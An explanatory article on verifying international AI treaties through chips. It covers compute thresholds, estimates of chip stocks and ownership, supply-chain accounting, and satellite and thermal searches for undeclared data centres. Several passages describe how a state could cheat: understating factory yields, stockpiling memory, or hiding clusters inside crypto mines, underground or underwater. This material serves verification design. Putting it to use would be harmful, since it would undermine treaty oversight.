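# Hardware-based verification of international AI agreements

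## What hardware verification has to establish

Hardware-based verification means checking whether states keep to an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) by examining the computer chips that AI systems run on. Inspectors and instruments would count the chips, find the buildings that house them and collect evidence of what they compute. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete.

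No such agreement on AI exists. The closest is a US–Chinese dialogue on "super intelligence", reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither measure would limit training runs or give inspectors access to data centres. Later that month, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

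Researchers are designing checks before any such treaty has become law because the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others comply (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology, finds that the international proposals all depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard governance would require.

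### Why the proposals fasten on chips

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training means adjusting those weights, usually over weeks or months, until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to translate a letter. The weights of the leading openly published models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, and fit on a portable drive. Developers also save copies on many machines throughout training. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, so a state that destroyed a dangerous model as promised could have no way to prove it.

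Chips are easier to govern, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips in power-hungry buildings, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips from buyers much more easily than data or algorithms. Anyone can count chips and calculate their computing power. Very few firms control the supply. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Chips are also expensive. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips usually used as the unit of account in this literature, cost about $500,000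 in 2025.

Verifiers could in principle track datasets, algorithms or electricity instead of AI chips. Baker and colleagues compare these candidates by how specialised each is and how much space it takes up. Datasets and algorithms fit on a disk, which makes them hard to track. Electricity use leaves large physical traces, but electricity also powers everything else, so accounting for it would mean prying into much unrelated activity. AI chips are both bulky and fairly specialised, so a verifier can account for them with less intrusion.

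The same hardware economics explain why most proposals restrict training and leave inference largely alone. Barnett puts a frontier training run at 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the resulting model. Once a dangerous model exists, a verifier would have to watch every small cluster able to run it. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research points out that most inference chips can also train models, so a state's claim that it uses a data centre "only for inference" needs checking. It also calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do, so proof that a model took less than a given amount of computing does not show that the model is safe.

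### Declarations, commitments and attestations

Baker and colleagues take two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that has to show its compliance, here a state together with its companies, and the verifier is the state or international body that checks. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, the Chinese government and its cloud companies would be the prover when American inspectors examined Chinese data centres. The roles would be reversed when Chinese inspectors examined data centres in Virginia. The prover first declares which large clusters it has and what it uses them for.

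Such declarations involve an AI company's most valuable secrets, so nearly every design uses two cryptographic tools that let a verifier check data without taking a copy away. One is the commitment. Suppose a company saves a snapshot of its model's weights in March. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the verifier. In September, the company provides the March snapshot in a secured room at the verifier's request, and the verifier hashes it again. If anyone has altered even one weight, the strings will not match. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it also cannot show that the snapshot was genuine in March, so the verifier still has to test the contents.

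The other tool is attestation, a signed statement by a device about itself. A chip might hold a secret key that its owner cannot read, and use it to sign a statement that it is chip number 4417 and runs version 12 of the approved firmware. The signature can be trusted only if the chip will not start with unapproved software (secure boot) and the key stays secret. MIRI warns that the security of current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key, after which the attacker could sign any statement.

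### Three tasks that stand or fall together

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, begin from the principle that wherever enough computing capacity exists to break an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They derive three tasks from it:

- bring new chips under control, by making sure that every relevant chip goes from the factory to a monitored site;
- find existing chips that their owners have hidden;
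- make sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden.

Most existing chips would enter the system through declarations when the agreement starts, and verifiers would then search for any that were left out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem more coarsely, into unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. Separating new chips from existing ones is useful because new chips pass through a few factories, while existing ones may be anywhere.

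Failure at any of these tasks undoes success at the others. If inspectors fully monitor every declared data centre but the state keeps a few thousand undeclared chips in a disused factory, it can carry out the forbidden training run there. If a search finds all the hidden chips but new ones leak out of the supply chain, another hidden stock builds up and the search has to start over. And if the verifier knows where every chip is but cannot tell what the chips are computing, the state can train the forbidden model at a declared site, even with inspectors present.

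Baker and colleagues argue that a prover that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest part. They add that a state could cheat a little in several places, say with some unreported work at declared sites and some at a hidden one, and stay below the limit in each. They propose giving every part of the system a margin, for example by setting the limit for each at half of the overall limit.

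Koopmanschap and Barten sorted eight published proposals by task and found far more ideas for monitoring known chips than for controlling new ones or finding hidden ones. Yet they expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to fail as thresholds drop. Their analysis assumes that each government enforces the rules at home, and does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

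### From a number of chips to a training run

Agreements of this kind usually set limits in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.4. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which the agreement forbids a training run or requires a licence for it. If an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP violates it.

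Inspectors cannot see FLOP. They can see chips, and a simple formula connects the two:

time = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilisation)

A chip's speed is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, about 10¹⁵ for an H100. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run. In a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 therefore performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s for that long, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290.

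These figures depend on the assumptions. Baker and colleagues use 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the same chip in a cost estimate, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation with numbers stored in eight bits, a less precise format in which chips calculate faster. At that speed and utilisation, the 10²⁵ run needs only about 1,170 H100s. A treaty that did not specify the number format would leave a loophole of roughly a factor of two.

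A cheat can also exceed a compute limit by running its chips for longer. A declared site with 1,000 H100s passes 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290 days without adding any chips, so a correct chip count does not establish that the site stayed below the limit. Counting chips is enough by itself only when the cluster is too small to matter, such as one with 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

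### Where the thresholds lie

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined name a threshold. They are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table gives the values as Koopmanschap and Barten report them, and the last column is calculated using the formula above.

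| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Clusters licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | H100s needed to reach the training ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 16 H100s | not set | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | not set | not set | not set | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 290,000 |
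| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 290,000 |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, so their effects would be very different. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A ban at 10²⁷ would still allow runs above that level. A ban at 10²⁴ would forbid anyone to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two openly published models of 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by estimates that Scher and colleagues cite. They defend their lower limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and that setting the limit too high would be a worse mistake than setting it too low.

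*A Narrow Path* caps the speed of a cluster at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If that refers to rated speed, it allows about 10,000 H100s in one cluster, which would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The cap on cluster speed would therefore limit developers long before the cap on training did. Aguirre's cap on cluster speed is ten times higher, which shortens that time to about 290 days.

### Why the thresholds have to fall

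Any such number goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a two- to six-fold reduction a year, and Barnett cites estimates from three-fold to sixty-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability and assumes that capability C depends on training compute F as C = k log F + b, where k measures how much capability rises with compute and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a constant recipe, give an average k of 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore shrinks each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This estimate is uncertain because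 k varies between the Llama generations, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to fifty-fold.

Even the central estimate, that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, creates problems for a treaty. If some dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, or 2,900 H100s running for a hundred days, it would take about 480 chips next year, 80 the year after and 13 in the third year. Barnett distinguishes two consequences. The legal limit at monitored sites has to come down, or the capability becomes lawful to build. Clusters that used to be too small to monitor also become large enough to build it in breach of the agreement. Better chips and methods for training over slow connections make this second problem worse, because the same computing then fits into smaller or more scattered facilities.

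The curve may not continue smoothly down to very small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to the switch from older LSTM networks to the transformer, and finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. For runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an H100 finishes in under a minute, ten years of progress may have improved efficiency by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating to a dangerous model trained on one home computer, but it is less reassuring for the proposed bans, which apply to runs at least eight orders of magnitude larger.

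Barnett concludes that governments wanting restraint for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some AI research as well, and suggests going well beyond counting chips by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Baker and colleagues think holding back a given capability indefinitely is probably unviable. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest systems while others prepare defences. Limits on chip production or on costly algorithmic experiments could gain more time, but with drawbacks. If the six-fold figure is roughly right, an agreement that doesn't restrict research has a few years at most before its threshold corresponds to a cluster small enough to fit in a cupboard.

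## Accounting for chips from factory to data centre

No public register of the world's AI chips exists. The nearest thing is *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research group Epoch AI estimates how many chips the main designers have sold since 2022. A companion database breaks those chips down by owner. The researchers worked from company accounts, press reports and analysts' estimates, with no special access to factories or data centres, so their estimates are a fair test of how well outsiders can count chips from public records alone.

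### A count built from company accounts

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the revenue the company reports each quarter for AI computing hardware. It splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. For example, its estimate for the A100 chip in the first quarter of 2022 is 147,645 units, with a range of 113,423 to 191,482. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI calculates their number from Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of what a TPU costs to make. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' figures.

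Price is the weakest input when chip sales are estimated from revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion outside China, or $25,000 each. But the researchers attribute about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price or 4.2 million at $30,000. For the next generation, Blackwell, their model gives 2.54 million chips, 460,000 fewer than Huang's figure of 3 million, even though Nvidia's disclosures are the most informative of any company's. In most of the database's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

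Chips differ greatly in speed, so the database converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each model can perform per second. The 147,645 A100s equal 46,554 H100-equivalents, while a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million. A treaty register would have to list physical chips, because inspectors can count those, and convert them only when comparing a stock with a compute threshold.

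By the end of 2025, the designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running. The estimate assumes that chips start operating three months after sale, so the other 4 million would have been in warehouses, in transit or in half-finished server halls. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole industry had sold in all previous years. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, and the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a treaty took effect in early 2027, more than half of the computing power it covered would be about a year old or less.

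### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates each large buyer's share of the chips from Nvidia's statements, analysts' figures and the buyers' capital spending, and puts the remainder under "Other". Koopmanschap and Barten used a version of these estimates that totals 20.2 million. They call the units chips, but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because they include only 1.12 million for Chinese buyers. That is less than the number of H20s (a slower Nvidia chip made for China) in 2024 and Huawei chips in 2025 combined, which were about a million and 800,000 respectively.

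Of the 20.2 million, 15.7 million, or 78%, have a named owner. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million owned by Chinese buyers, whom the database treats as one group, and 3.36 million owned by everyone else. According to Epoch AI, this last group includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, state-backed projects, private firms and national laboratories. Most of these owners haven't published what they bought, but they are probably not hiding anything.

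Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave around a million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling is only as accurate as the total. An error of 1% in the total is about 202,000 H100-equivalents, enough for twenty facilities of 10,000, each able to finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. A count based on prices and revenue has an error well above 1%.

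The ownership data list chips under the cloud company that owns them, even if a developer such as OpenAI rents them, and do not record which country the chips are in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* has matched about 44% of the world's capacity to 86 sites. A third count, based on customs records, puts 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. By ownership, China's share is 5.5%, or about 9% after adding the group's median estimate for smuggled chips.

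### Opening a treaty account

A treaty would replace much of this guesswork with declarations and access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology approach in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, while other inspectors monitor the chip factories. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could begin immediately if states granted access. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, while the chips all come through a narrow supply chain.

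The accounting would begin with each state declaring every AI chip on its territory on an agreed date, with the chip's model, serial number, owner and site. The list would have to include broken chips and those in warehouses, or a state could keep an undeclared reserve. Inspectors would then compare the list with the sellers' records. If Nvidia's records showed 50,000 chips going to a company listed as owning 45,000, the company would have to account for the other 5,000.

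Serial numbers are useful only if owners cannot move them from one chip to another. A signed attestation is harder to fake than a number printed on the casing, as long as the chip's key stays secret. Inspectors could also run a short calculation on each chip they check, so that a dead chip or an empty casing does not pass for a working one.

New chips would be registered at the factory. In the regime Koopmanschap and Barten outline, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation at a monitored site. States would normally refuse transfers to places outside the regime, and a factory would have to stop production if inspectors could not track its output.

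For transfers inside the regime, both the sender and the receiver should file a report so that the two can be compared. Trade statistics already allow a crude version of this check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats this mismatch as consistent with smuggling. Serial numbers in both reports would identify the shipments that only one side had recorded.

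A treaty account needs to treat chip failures more strictly than a public estimate does. The sales database does not subtract retired chips, which makes little difference while the stock is growing so fast. Under a treaty, however, a state with a million chips could hide 30,000 a year by falsely reporting 3% of them as broken. A chip should therefore be removed from the account only after inspectors have confirmed its destruction.

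### The balance equation

At the end of each period, the verifier can compare the books with what inspectors find:

missing chips = opening stock + factory output + transfers in − transfers out − confirmed destruction − chips found

Suppose a state starts the year with 1,000,000 H100s. Its factories make 300,000 more, it imports 50,000 and exports 20,000, and inspectors watch it destroy 10,000. According to its records, it should then have 1,320,000. If inspectors count only 1,314,000, then 6,000 are missing. These are less than half a per cent of the total, but they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven weeks.

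Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance for uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". They have to tolerate some, because they can't weigh every gram stuck in pipes and filters. Finished chips are separate objects, so their account should balance exactly, and every missing chip needs an explanation.

Inspectors could draw serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips, rather than examine every chip each year. If a share f of the entries is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% false entries, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, whether the register holds one million chips or twenty million. Smaller gaps take more checks to find. If 10,000 of the 20.2 million registered chips are missing, inspectors need about 6,000 checks for the same chance. Inspectors would also have to seal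 sites or visit several at once, so that the state could not show them the same chips twice.

This method finds registered chips that are not where they should be, but it cannot find chips that the state never registered. To find those, the verifier depends on the factory and sales records behind the opening declaration, and on searches for hidden sites.

### What inspectors can count along the supply chain

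Inspectors can count the output of each step in making an AI chip. A factory first prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer. Each copy, once cut from the wafer, is called a die. The logic die does the calculations, and it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. In advanced packaging, a factory mounts the logic dies and the memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring.

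| Stage | Main suppliers | What inspectors can count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML for the most advanced type | Machines sold, installed and serviced | Older machines can also make AI chips, at higher cost |
| Logic dies | TSMC, and SMIC in China | Wafers started, dies cut, dies that pass testing | The share that passes varies and is easy to misstate |
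| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and CXMT in China | Stacks made and delivered | Buyers can stockpile stacks, or design chips around other memory |
| Advanced packaging | Chiefly TSMC | Dies and stacks going in, finished chips coming out | Some packages fail, which makes room for false losses |
| Final test and server assembly | Several firms | Serial numbers | Chips can disappear before anyone registers them |

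Inspectors can check the records from one production stage against those from another because every chip model uses parts in fixed proportions. A Blackwell chip contains two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so a million chips need two million dies and eight million stacks, plus extra to cover losses. If memory makers delivered 8.8 million stacks for that batch and the packaging plant reported no unusual losses, someone has enough memory for another 100,000 chips.

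Epoch AI already makes a coarse version of this comparison. It estimates how many logic and packaging wafers, and how much HBM, the leading designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Its *AI chip components documentation* lists checking the chip-sales estimates as one use of the data. However, the HBM figures are in dollars, so they depend on prices as well as quantities, whereas treaty inspectors would want the number of stacks.

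Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could, as a last resort, halt chip production altogether if tracking failed, since only a handful of factories, packaging plants and memory makers would have to stop. Their paper considers whether this is technically feasible and does not address the commercial and political obstacles.

### Building a chip factory in secret

A state could try to evade the accounting by making chips in an undeclared factory. It would need lithography machines, the many other tools that etch, coat and inspect wafers, a cleanroom, large supplies of pure water and chemicals, and engineers who have made such chips before. It would also have to make or obtain high-bandwidth memory and package the finished parts. These activities would leave traces. ASML and other toolmakers know whom they supplied and whose machines they service, tools would be missing from declared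 factories, and specialists would leave their jobs without an obvious new employer. Satellite images could show the construction, and any worker could become a whistleblower.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert factories cannot produce frontier AI chips today because of the size and complexity required, and that this will probably hold for the next few years. They give little detail, but China's experience supports them. Although its factories operate openly and with state support, China has no advanced lithography machines of its own and probably will not have them until after 2030, according to Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines that must expose each layer several times. A secret programme would face the same difficulties and would also have to hide its suppliers.

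A state could make enough chips to cheat from a small number of wafers. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has roughly half the speed of an H100 and uses two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 such dies. If half of them work, 10,000 H100-equivalents require only about 570 wafers. The state would still need a complete production line, and that line would expose the cheating.

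A small secret chip factory would become more plausible if the compute threshold fell. If a dangerous training run needed only a few hundred mediocre chips, a state could make them with an older and simpler process. Chinese lithography machines would also make the factory harder to detect, since foreign toolmakers would have no record of them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre housing its chips. They suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips to delay the problem further.

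A state could also make undeclared chips without a secret wafer factory by hiding finished dies and memory before the treaty takes effect and assembling them later. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of which Huawei had stockpiled. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, China had built up 13 million memory stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of these chips. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million of the stacks in the month between the announcement of US restrictions and their start. A state with a similar stockpile would need only a packaging line, which is still demanding but much less so than a wafer factory. The opening declaration should therefore list loose dies and memory stacks along with finished chips.

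### When the state owns the factories

China's own chip factories pose a harder problem than a secret factory, because China could declare them while under-reporting what they make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. These chips are slower than Nvidia's, so the 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output but enough to fill 88 facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

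Inspectors can estimate a factory's output as follows:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ logic dies per chip

Yield, the share of dies that work, drops exponentially as dies get larger because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Assuming, for illustration, 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work but only 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies. Huawei reduced its die size from 665 to 400 square millimetres between the 910C and the 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. Outsiders are uncertain of SMIC's actual yields, which Tom's Hardware describes only as low.

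A chipmaker could hide a useful number of chips by slightly understating its yield. Huawei's 1.5 million chips need 3 million working dies. If the true yield is 50%, SMIC has to print 6 million. By reporting 49%, it could hide 60,000 good dies, enough for 30,000 chips, or about 17,600 H100-equivalents at Huawei's 2026 mix of models. Yields can change by more than one percentage point as engineers improve a process, so the reported figure would not look suspicious. To detect this, inspectors would have to count the wafers going in, watch the tests that separate good dies from bad ones, and see the rejects destroyed.

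The state could also divert whole wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. The 570 wafers in the earlier example are about 1% of one month's capacity, or 0.08% of a year's.

Memory is easier to check than wafers because China has much less of it. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese manufacturers will supply enough high-bandwidth memory for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. Making 20,000 undeclared chips, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, would take 8% of that supply. An inspector would be much more likely to notice 8% of the memory missing than a thousandth of the wafers, which could easily be overlooked.

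This check would miss half of Huawei's expected output, though. Epoch AI believes that 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips will be 950PRs, which use a slower and cheaper type of memory, similar to what phones contain. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt. A treaty would have to count the logic dies for these chips directly, since their memory is too common to serve as a bottleneck.

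Inspectors might catch some under-reporting of chips by estimating how much computing a state's AI companies need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presents two separate estimates of China's computing capacity, one from counting the chips it has obtained and the other from working out what its companies need to train and serve their models. If a state's known AI services needed more computing than its declared chips could supply, inspectors would have good reason to look for undeclared ones. This method would miss a hidden cluster used only for a secret training run.

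The memory check will also weaken as Chinese production grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, when memory will begin to limit Huawei's output less. The memory for 20,000 undeclared chips will then be a much smaller share of Chinese production, and inspectors will have to rely more on tracking individual dies through plants the Chinese state controls.

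## Finding data centres that were never declared

Unregistered chips still need a building, a large power supply and cooling, all of which a verifier can look for from outside the country. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA already uses satellite images to check states' nuclear declarations and plan inspections. Informants, spies and inspectors would also help, but a search usually needs some physical sign to start from.

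### Heat, cooling and electricity

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, a cabinet just over two metres tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres. Fans and air conditioning can't remove that much heat, so liquid carries it out of the racks. Water then takes it outdoors, usually to cooling towers, which evaporate some of the water, or to air-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators with fans.

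Satellites can photograph the equipment that stands outside a data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes its survey of AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

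Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for concealed sites. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one at 3.5-metre resolution that shows the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin mine in Texas. But the mine is one of the largest in the United States and SatVu knew where to point the camera, so the image is weak evidence that heat would reveal a small site at an unknown location.

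Electricity records could also help reveal an undeclared data centre, because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. The verifier would need the utility's cooperation to get these records, and a state could avoid the grid by generating its own power, though at large sites the generators are visible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that by April 2025, photographs from a chartered aeroplane had shown 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15.

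### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs weaken as data centres shrink from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000, 1,000 and 100. They assume about 1 kW per chip, so the largest site draws about 100 MW and the smallest about 100 kW.

About 2,000 square metres is enough space for 10,000 chips, but the building needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Cooling equipment on that scale is unusual for such a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The electricity use is less distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw that much around the clock, as do many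 of the 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

A site with 1,000 chips does not need cooling towers and can use air-cooled chillers like those on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. It draws a steady 1 MW, as a cold-storage warehouse might. A data centre with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units, and its power draw does not stand out among those of millions of mid-sized customers.

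Network traffic is little help in finding undeclared data centres, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. Sensors can pick up the vibration and noise of compressors and fans, but someone has to place them near the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The external signs of a data centre depend on its power use, not its computing capacity. If the next generation of chips does twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW building will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000 and look the same from above.

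### What searches have found so far

The 10,000-chip figure rests largely on a single test. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are a very small sample, and a program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range.

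Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the test does not establish the smallest site anyone could detect. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research. But a national search would also produce false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand in a country with five million commercial buildings, analysts would have to check 5,000 buildings to find perhaps one hidden site.

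Epoch AI's survey is a larger test of a different kind. An early version located sites holding about 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the ownership data. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the survey covered 46% of operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The researchers looked mainly for large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, so the gap in coverage is not evidence that anyone is hiding chips. They note that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of capacity.

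Epoch AI's survey relied heavily on leads that a secret site would not provide. The researchers start with company announcements, news reports and social media posts, then use satellite images to find the exact location. After the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, noticed freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists likewise finds optical satellite images useful for following construction at a known site but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Its report covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear outward signs.

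Some large sites also lack the most useful sign, obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon's standard data centre has none, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power, but a state that cared more about secrecy than cost could still use it by spacing its chips out in a bigger building.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

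All these results come from data centres whose owners had little reason to disguise them. If a state tried to conceal its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They are very uncertain about concealment and say it needs much more study.

Builders could hide a data centre next to something that already uses a lot of power. Some American cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100s inside a mine that size would add about 2% to its electricity use, and the cluster's cooling units would be among many others. Builders could also put the data centre underground, where satellite images would show only the entrances and whatever carries the heat away. Seismic sensors nearby could detect the machinery, but the builders could install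 dampers to absorb the vibration.

Baker and colleagues warn that verifiers would also struggle to find data centres under water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) assess that possibility in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, using engineering data and rough calculations. They imagine a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents housed in 75 to 100 sealed steel pods on the seabed and drawing 150 to 200 MW. Each pod would draw 2 MW, more than any independently verified underwater pod so far. In the best-documented precedent, Microsoft's Project Natick kept one 240 kW pod with 864 servers and no AI chips off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land.

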